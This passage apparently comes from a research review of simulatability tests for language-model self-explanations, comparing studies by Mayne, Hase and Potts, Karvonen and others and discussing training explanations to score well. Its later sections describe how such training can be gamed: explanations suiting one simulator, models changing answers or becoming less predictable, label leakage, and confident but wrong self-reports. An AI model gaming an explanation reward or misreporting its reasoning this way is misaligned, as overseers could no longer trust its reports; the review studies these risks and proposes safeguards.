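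Mayne and colleagues also averaged the simulators' scores within smaller panels and compared the rankings from all possible panels of the same size. These figures look better at least partly because the panels share members. Any two panels of four drawn from the same five simulators have three in common, so their rankings would be similar even if the five simulators' scores were unrelated. The last column shows roughly what W would be in that case if the scores were also equally spread out.

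| Simulators per panel | Possible panels | Reported W | W with unrelated simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.861 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.906 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.950 | 0.8 |

The increase from 0.75 to 0.950 comes from averaging and overlap, so it isn't evidence of further agreement. A more useful measure is how closely a completely new panel would reproduce the ranking. Given an average correlation of 0.69, the standard formula for averaged ratings gives an expected correlation of about 0.92 between the rankings of two separate panels of five. That is high, but it assumes that the new simulators would resemble the old ones.

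### Simulators from the target model's family

A new panel of simulators might rank the models differently if the original simulators favoured related models. All five came from developers whose models were also targets, and earlier research found that language models used as judges favour their own text. Gemma 3 27B's apparent bias towards Gemma explanations fits this pattern, but Gemini 3 Flash showed the opposite tendency, and the two OpenAI simulators showed no preference for the GPT-5 models. Mayne and colleagues do not comment on Qwen3-32B, which was both a simulator and a target.

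These are impressions from charts, without a statistical test, and they don't suggest a general rule. A judge can favour an explanation by giving it a higher mark, but a simulator can favour one only by predicting better after reading it, perhaps because it is familiar with how related models write. The explanation would then be more useful to that simulator, though not necessarily to anyone else.

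Averaging over five simulators divides the effect of any one simulator's bias by five, which protects large differences between target models but not small ones. For example, Gemma 3 4B leads Qwen3-32B by 0.9 points of NSG, and that lead would disappear if the Gemma simulator had overstated it by about five points.

### Prompts and random seeds

Rewording the target model's prompt had little effect on its NSG. On the heart disease records, Mayne and colleagues told Qwen3-32B that it was a medical diagnosis assistant, a physician or a cardiologist, and left the other instructions unchanged. They made similar changes for the income and breast cancer records. Across the three datasets, the three versions of the prompt had NSGs of 27.4%, 29.9% and 26.3%, each with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. These figures are consistent with no effect, but their range of 3.6 points is as wide as the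 gap between the first and ninth models in the ranking. The baseline can also affect the order. The second prompt had a higher NSG than the first even though simulators predicted slightly less accurately with its explanations (79.9% against 80.5%), because their baseline accuracy fell further.

The amount of reasoning before an answer may matter more. In an experiment that swapped explanations between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, Claude's own explanations had an NSG of 33.9% without reasoning and 39.8% at the highest reasoning setting. A separate comparison of reasoning levels found no clear trend for GPT-5.2. The ranking of models therefore depends partly on the settings the researchers chose.

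*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, the replication of *ConSim*, deals with random variation more thoroughly than most studies. Each run of the test used one seed, which fixes the random choices, and produced only 20 predictions. One prediction therefore changes a run's score by five points, and at 70% accuracy the standard error is about ten points. The researchers ran 50 seeds and combined them into ten groups of five, which gives 100 predictions per group and a standard error of about 4.6 points. That is still larger than the one- to three-point gains they were trying to detect, so a comparison based on one group would be unreliable.

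The replication also compared two formats for the simulator's prompt. The new format placed explanations next to their examples, put importance values into words and asked for one prediction at a time. It raised scores significantly for eight of ten prompt types, but the ranking stayed mostly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.87 between the two formats.

The broad order of the methods also stayed the same with different classifiers, a different simulator and some different datasets. As in the original study, three methods of extracting concepts scored above the baseline without explanations, and two others were near the bottom. However, when class names are hidden, a ranking could be stable merely because the same methods reveal those names best every time.

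Changing the simulator affected the results more. The three simulators that agreed on about 85% of their predictions also showed similar small gains from explanations, but a study that used only the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, would have reached the opposite conclusion.

### Target models that answer inconsistently

To find how much inconsistent answers limit NSG, Mayne and colleagues had two target models answer all the counterfactual questions many times. They then calculated the score a perfect predictor would get by always predicting each model's most common answer to each question.

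| | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible NSG | 77.8% | 91.0% |
| Measured NSG | 35.6% | 34.9% |
| Measured NSG as a share of the highest possible | 46% | 38% |

Inconsistent answers account for about a third of the gap between Qwen's NSG and 100%, and about a seventh of Gemma's. These figures support Mayne and colleagues' conclusion that most of the gap has other causes.

The ceiling also matters for comparing the two models. Their measured NSGs are practically equal, but Qwen's is a larger share of the maximum its answers allow. Ranking by NSG penalizes inconsistent models even if their explanations are equally good. That can suit someone who wants to anticipate a model's answers, who has good reason to care about inconsistency, but inconsistency isn't a fault in the explanation unless the explanation conveys more certainty than the model's behaviour justifies.

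The calculation probably understates the effect of inconsistency, because the perfect predictor doesn't depend on the target model's first answer. A real simulator relies on one answer to the original question and an explanation of it. If that answer was unusual for the model, even an honest explanation may lead the simulator to predict the model's next answer incorrectly.

### Chain-of-thought or post-hoc explanations

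Studies disagree on whether chain-of-thought or post-hoc explanations are better for prediction, which suggests that findings about explanations are not stable. The table gives simulation precision for the first two studies and simulatability gain for the third, averaged over target models when a study had more than one.

| Study and condition | Chain-of-thought | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, StrategyQA | 79.2% | 80.4% |
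| Chen and colleagues, preference data | 89.7% | 88.4% |
| Limpijankit and colleagues, news, human annotators | 81% | 89% |
| Limpijankit and colleagues, news, GPT-4 Turbo as annotator | 84% | 76% |
| Limpijankit and colleagues, medical, human annotators | 51% | 59% |
| Limpijankit and colleagues, medical, GPT-4 Turbo as annotator | 50% | 66% |
| *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, weaker simulator | 30.2 points | 31.5 points |
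| The same study, stronger simulator | 14.9 points | 15.6 points |

The differences in the first and third studies are about one point, and in the first they go in opposite directions on the two datasets. (That paper's text swaps the two directions by mistake.) The differences in the second study are larger, but for news summaries the order reversed between the human and automated evaluations. The two evaluations also used different target models, and the human one covered only 15 explanations of each type per task, so the models, the annotators or chance could explain the reversal. Only the medical results favour post-hoc explanations in both evaluations, and there the two types of explanation were tested on different sets of inputs.

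Mayne and colleagues randomly varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer, so their main results can't settle the matter. The advantage of Qwen 3 models' explanations over their reasoning traces doesn't settle it either, because the prompt asked for the important factors in the explanations but not in the traces.

These studies suggest that it makes little difference on yes-or-no questions whether a model writes its answer or its explanation first. A June 2026 study found a very different result.

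### Influential passages and self-written rationales

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth compared explanations that models write themselves with *verbalized feature attributions*, which report in words which parts of the input most influenced the answer. The target models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, answered questions from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. Some questions look answerable but aren't, and the correct response to those is "NA".

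For each of 1,204 pairs, Hong and Roth picked one question as the original and another about the same passage as the counterfactual input. The simulator, GPT-5 mini, predicted the target model's answer in words, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the target model's answer exactly, apart from minor differences in form. A second score, which gave credit for partly matching words, showed much the same pattern.

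The explanations came from MExGen, which finds influential text by changing parts of the passage and measuring the effect on the answer. They took four forms: a quotation of the most influential sentence, the most influential word, both, or a fluent sentence that GPT-4o-mini wrote from both. For a question about who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805, the sentence version quoted the passage's statement about Arthur Woolf's engine, while the word version gave only "Arthur" as the most important word.

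The table shows the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points. The last column comes from a check that used DeepSeek-R1 instead of GPT-5 mini as the simulator.

| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Llama, DeepSeek-R1 as simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 | 17.9 |
| Influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 3.9 |
| Sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 | 3.9 |
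| Post-hoc | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 | −0.1 |

The six kinds of explanation for Llama ranked in the same order with both simulators, although influential sentences and the combined version were nearly tied under DeepSeek-R1. The scores were very different. The gain from influential sentences was 16.9 points with one simulator and 3.9 with the other, so a claim about how much they help would depend almost entirely on the simulator.

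The matching order is also surprising because the simulators often made different predictions. They gave the same answer to 53% of questions with chain-of-thought explanations but only 14% with rewritten explanations, largely because DeepSeek-R1 predicted "NA" much more often. Simulators can therefore produce similar rankings without high agreement on individual predictions. The *ConSim* replication suggests that they may also produce different rankings despite high agreement, since differences of a few points between explanation types can easily reverse when simulators disagree on 15% of predictions.

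Chain-of-thought explanations clearly did best here. For Llama, they corrected 332 wrong predictions and made 43 correct ones wrong, while post-hoc explanations corrected 90 and made 51 wrong. Hong and Roth's earlier study found post-hoc explanations slightly ahead, and the difference between the two studies is too large to be noise.

One possible reason is that explanations gave the simulator information about the passage. Hong and Roth write that the simulator sees the original input, which includes the passage, but their printed prompt contains only the questions, the first answer and the explanation. In one example, GPT-5 mini predicted without an explanation that the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded in 1890. It correctly predicted "NA" when given the target model's reasoning, which included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, founded in 1263.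 GPT-5 mini probably would not have predicted 1890 if it had seen the passage.

For Llama, quoting a randomly chosen sentence from the passage raised accuracy by about 4.5 points, while quoting the sentence MExGen chose raised it by 16.9. The selection therefore mattered, but some of the benefit came from seeing any part of the passage. Seeing the passage's content can't explain all of the benefit, because the rewritten explanations conveyed many of the same facts as the quoted sentences but raised accuracy by only about two points. Rerunning the test with the passage in the prompt would show how much of each gain remains.

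Another of Hong and Roth's experiments suggests that much of the gain isn't specific to the target model. They gave GPT-5 mini one model's chain of thought and asked it to predict another model's answers. For each target model, reasoning from the other two models produced, on average, between 87% and 94% of the gain produced by the target's own reasoning. Mayne and colleagues found almost the same range when they swapped explanations, using different models and a very different task. This unfavorable result for self-explanations may be the most stable one in either study.

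The ranking was less stable when Hong and Roth replaced the prompted simulator with a trained one. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to imitate each target model's answers, with or without the target's explanations as extra training data. At test time, the trained model saw the new question and passage but no explanation. Training on chain-of-thought explanations improved its predictions of Llama's answers by 15.3 points, compared with 0.5 for post-hoc explanations. For Mistral, post-hoc explanations helped more, with a gain of 4.3 points compared with 3.3 for chain-of-thought. Influential sentences, which had come second with GPT-5 mini, made almost no difference for Mistral and lowered accuracy by a point for Llama. An explanation with useful facts about one passage may help a simulator that reads it, but training on that explanation may not help a model predict the target's answers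 about other passages.

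## What happens when explanations are trained to score well

Researchers can also train the target model so that its explanations lead simulators to correct predictions. Chen and colleagues proposed this after finding that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. A language model would predict the target's answers from each explanation, and reinforcement learning would make high-scoring explanations more likely. Mayne and colleagues similarly suggested using NSG as a training incentive.

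Training explanations to score well is attractive because nobody has to supply correct explanations for the model to learn from. But the reward depends only on whether predictions match answers, so it can rise without the model describing its original reasoning any better. The table shows five ways this could happen, using GPT-4's explanation about the BLT.

| How the score rises | What GPT-4 might do | Evidence |
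|---|---|---|
| The explanation states answers to expected inputs | Add that pork belly is easy to find in Casablanca | Partly documented |
| The explanation makes a narrower claim | Say only that bacon is hard to find there | Reasoning |
| The explanation suits one simulator | Adopt wording that happens to steer that simulator to the right guess | Mostly reasoning |
| The model's answers change | Start answering that pork belly is hard to find | Documented |
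| The model becomes harder to predict without the explanation | Give more surprising answers and announce them | A documented risk of one reward |

If GPT-4 changed its answer about pork belly, its explanation would become accurate, but it would describe the changed model rather than the original one. When a test hides the class names, an explanation can also score well by revealing them, which is called label leakage. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, an explanation that only named the class outscored every real method, so training on that score would reward the model for naming classes.

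### Rewarding chain-of-thought explanations

Hase and Potts come closest to carrying out the proposal in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. In their main experiments, the original question contains a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. The counterfactual input is the same question without the cue. Training works as follows:

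1. The target model reasons in writing and answers both questions, each of which has two options.
2. A simulator reads the reasoning and answer for the question with the cue, then predicts the answer to the question without it.
3. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the target model rewrites the reasoning, with up to ten attempts to get a correct prediction.
4. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the unsuccessful reasoning less likely. An example counts five times as much if the reasoning changed the simulator's prediction from wrong to right, or from right to wrong.

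The main target model was gpt-oss-120b, with Qwen3-235B-A22B as the simulator. Hase and Potts measured how well the simulator could tell whether a cue had influenced the answer:

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers recognized)

G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 12% of influenced answers before training and 87% after, with false alarms below 3%. Without the reasoning, its predictions were about as accurate as before, so the improvement came from the reasoning.

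The gains were much smaller when a language model wrote related questions instead. Simulator accuracy rose by about two points, but not always because of the explanations. The advantage of seeing the reasoning grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 on SNLI and to 3.0 on a set of questions about justice. On everyday moral questions and law questions, the simulator also became more accurate without the reasoning, so the target model's answers had become easier to predict. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy fell slightly.

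### Did the gains carry over?

The gains with cues carried over to new cues and new datasets. With six cues left out of the target model's training, G-mean reached 81% when training included rewriting and about 67% with reinforcement learning alone. In another experiment, training gpt-oss-20b on MMLU raised G-mean by 28 to 47 points on science, medical and moral questions from other datasets.

The training had little effect with cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. Even when Hase and Potts trained Qwen3-235B-A22B on such cues, its G-mean on test questions rose only from 53% to 57%. They also found no transfer between questions with cues and questions written by a language model, so learning to admit the influence of cues did not teach a model to explain itself in general.

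It is less clear whether the gains would hold for a simulator not used in training. Training worked with both Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-V3 as simulators, but each time the same simulator seems to have supplied the reward and measured the result. This shows that the method doesn't depend on one particular simulator, but not that explanations trained with one would help another.

### Explanations that anticipate the test

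One example shows why a better score is hard to interpret. Qwen3-235B-A22B was asked why a man who started a fire in a restaurant was guilty of arson, and was told that the Stanford professor Robert Sapolsky favoured option B. Before training, the model gave legal grounds for B. After training, it gave arguments for A and wrote that it would normally answer A, but would "defer to his judgment" and choose B.

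A simulator can easily predict from this that the model would answer A without the cue. The explanation nearly states that answer, because the rewriting instructions require the rewriter to begin with strong support for the model's answer without the cue and then say that the cue changed it. The explanation correctly describes the cue's effect on the answer, but the model may not originally have considered A and then deferred to the professor. Because the model writes its reasoning before its answer, training may also have taught it to start deciding this way.

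In a variant of the experiment, Hase and Potts put the cue in the counterfactual input instead, so the target model had to explain itself before seeing the cue. The model began guessing which cue would appear, and a wrong guess made the explanation useless to the simulator. For example, it might explain how it would treat a comment marking the correct answer when the next question cited a professor. Hase and Potts suggest that this may also be why the gains were small on freely written questions, since the model can't tell in advance what it needs to explain.

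Another problem is that extra weight on corrected predictions rewards the model for following cues. Reasoning can only correct a prediction that would otherwise be wrong, and these simulators were usually wrong when a cue had influenced the answer. Hase and Potts chose a weight of five because it kept the influence of cues roughly constant in large models, and they warn that a higher weight can increase it. Training directly on NSG could have a similar effect, because a model can increase the possible gain by becoming less predictable without its explanation.

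### Changing the explanation or the behaviour

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis et al., 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to make its stated rules for refusing requests match its actual responses. A jury of language models, each given a different ethical outlook, provided the reward by scoring whether a response complied with the rule. Training could change the rules to fit the responses, the responses to fit the rules, or both.

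Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not used in the reward, then tested the results. It wrote 400 requests near the border between harmful and harmless and predicted whether the target model would refuse each one.

| What training changed | NSG |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −9% |
| Rules | 81% |
| Both | 66% |
| Responses | −29% |

The 81% is good evidence that training can produce explanations that help a new simulator on requests from a new generator. Gemini also used the rules to write requests that the model should refuse, and the share the model refused rose from 36% to 92%. But these explanations cover only whether the model refuses, and only one outside simulator tested them.

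Changing the responses raised the jury's score on unseen requests, but the rules then made Gemini's predictions worse. Pres and colleagues suggest that the rules were still vague, so that Llama's responses could fit its own reading of a rule without fitting Gemini's. This is the closest documented case of training that suits one judge. The training also reduced the success rate of attacks in a safety test from 15% to 0.5%.

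Vague rules were also a problem in early versions of the training. Models often reported that they followed the principle "be safe" in every situation, which may be accurate but doesn't tell a reader what the model treats as safe. To prevent this, the prompt requires the model to state what it will refuse, what it will provide and under what conditions. A vague rule is also less likely to satisfy all the jurors, because their outlooks conflict. Pres and colleagues anticipated that a model could also score well by claiming to refuse everything and then doing so, so they added a penalty for unnecessary refusals.

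Behaviour can also change during training even when researchers try to prevent it. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if a cue were removed. They derived the correct explanations from the model's behaviour before training and penalised changes to its answers, but some answers still changed. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanations matched its new behaviour 63% to 82% of the time, depending on the task. Without the penalty, its answers changed more, and its explanations matched its old behaviour better than its new behaviour.

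### Training on tested explanations

In *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen and colleagues instead trained models to imitate explanations backed by experiments, without any reward from a simulator. To collect these explanations, they had the target model respond repeatedly to a large set of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looked for unexpected behaviour, then searched for its cause by editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour still occurred. For the test data, it ran 5 to 15 of these experiments per behaviour, with 30 responses for each measurement. For the training data, it ran fewer experiments and used 10 responses to save money. A separate judge then scored how well the experiments supported the explanation.

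In one case, a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. The investigator traced this to the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the investigator changed "I'm hooked on" to "I love", the story remained a comedy.

Karvonen and colleagues test predictions against the experiments rather than the explanations, because they don't assume the explanations are correct. A claim that an edit affects the behaviour counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. The false claims are hard to dismiss because the investigator had thought each of those edits worth trying.

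The two target models were Qwen3-8B, which Opus investigated, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which investigated itself. They trained on 21,780 and 33,922 explanations, respectively. In each training example, the model saw the original conversation and a question about why it had behaved that way, and learned to write a report listing the causes, the experiments that supported them, the explanations that the experiments had ruled out, and a final answer.

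The main test used investigations that the models had not trained on. Five simulators, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, judged the claims from the transcript alone and then with the target model's explanation. Explanations from the untrained models did not improve the judgments for either target. Explanations from the trained models helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

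A second test supports this account. The researchers gave the target models questions containing a cue, asked them to explain their answers, and checked whether their explanations attributed the answers to the cue. The cue had changed the answer in half the cases and had made little or no difference in the rest.

| Target model and type of cue | Blamed when it mattered, before → after training | Blamed when it didn't, before → after training |
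|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 1% → 84% | 1% → 82% |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU cues | 9% → 59% | 1% → 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, user's opinion | 0% → 61% | 0% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, MMLU cues | 38% → 70% | 3% → 29% |

Qwen3-8B learned to report that cues had influenced its answers, but not to distinguish the cues that had from those that hadn't. The larger model learned this distinction to some extent, but it still reported being influenced by about three in ten of the cues that had made no difference.

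The smaller model could learn to predict whether an edit would change its behaviour. In a separate run, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to answer this question with only "yes" or "no". On questions that included a user's opinion, it then said "yes" in 82% of cases where the opinion had changed its behaviour and 9% of cases where it hadn't. Predicting the effect of a named edit seems easier than picking the cause out of a long transcript. It may not require self-knowledge, since a different model trained on the same data predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour just as well.

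The trained explanations may be somewhat better than the simulator test suggests. When an investigation had found a single clear trigger, training made the models more likely to name it. Karvonen and colleagues consider this only preliminary evidence, because the same process produced both the training data and the test.

### Why the results differ from earlier ones

Mayne and colleagues found that explanations help simulators even without special training. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their own results differ because they used open-ended prompts, while the earlier study used structured records.

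This seems plausible. A patient record lists a few features, and an explanation can usefully identify which ones the model considered. A long conversation contains far more possible causes, and the investigator chose the behaviour because it was unexpected. The model's explanation of why it invented a file name or misread a line of code may be no better than a reader's guess.

The tests also differ in ways the authors don't discuss. In one test, about half of the claims were true before filtering, so a simulator could gain little by predicting change less often overall. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, predicting change less often may account for part of the gain. Testing the same target models on patient records and open-ended prompts, with equal shares of changed and unchanged answers in both, would show how much the task matters.

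Mayne and colleagues didn't train their target models, so only the results for untrained explanations are directly comparable with theirs. The harm to strong simulators' predictions doesn't contradict their findings. No simulator took part in the training, so the harm didn't come from a model exploiting a simulator's score. But if Gemma 3 12B had been the only simulator in the test, the training would have looked successful. A reward from such a simulator might have encouraged the same confident errors.

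### Safeguards

Testing with a simulator that didn't supply the reward can reveal explanations that suit only the simulator used in training. The new simulators should include stronger models, because weak ones didn't reveal the problem that Karvonen and colleagues found. They should also come from different developers, although even unrelated simulators can make the same mistake. Tests of explanations meant for people also need human simulators.

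Explanations can also be trained without a simulator in the reward. *RewardExplainer* (2026) trains explanations of reward models, which score other models' responses. To test an explanation that a certain quality raises the score, the method adds that quality to a low-scoring response and removes it from a high-scoring one. The explanation passes if the reward model's scores move as expected. A simulator's habits can't affect the result, but a careless edit might change the score for some other reason.

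Inputs from a new generator test whether explanations contain more than answers to expected questions. New questions from the same generator aren't enough, because the model can learn what that generator usually changes. The lack of transfer in Hase and Potts' study shows how much this matters. The new inputs should differ in both what they change and how they are worded.

Reporting generality beside precision would help expose explanations that claim very little. If GPT-4's explanation were only that bacon is hard to find in Casablanca, it would apply only to similar inputs and score low on generality. But an explanation that listed answers to ten unrelated questions would score well on both measures. A better protection against narrow claims is to fix the inputs in advance and require a prediction for each one, so that covering fewer inputs doesn't raise an explanation's score.

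Whichever simulators and inputs researchers use, they should check whether the target model's answers changed during training. Guo and colleagues measure this with what they call behavioural match:

behavioural match = share of input pairs on which the trained model gives the same answers as the original model, both with and without the cue

A low value is a warning, but it doesn't show how much of a score increase comes from changes in the model's answers. Researchers could measure this by saving the explanations and answers from before training, then scoring both the old and new explanations against both the old and new answers. The figures below are invented.

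| Simulator accuracy | Answers before training | Answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations from before training | 70% | 78% |
| Explanations from after training | 71% | 80% |

Accuracy rises by ten points overall, but eight of those points would have come from the change in the model's answers, even with the old explanations. A fair comparison should report accuracy on the cases where the answers stayed the same as well as the overall figure, since a trained model's explanations should describe its new behaviour where that differs from the old.

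Researchers can also directly limit how much training changes the model. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no predictions, they penalized departures from the original model's behaviour on ordinary conversations. Applying the penalty to 1% of training examples kept that behaviour almost unchanged, so the model's predictions were still about nearly the same model. The penalty didn't make those predictions more accurate.
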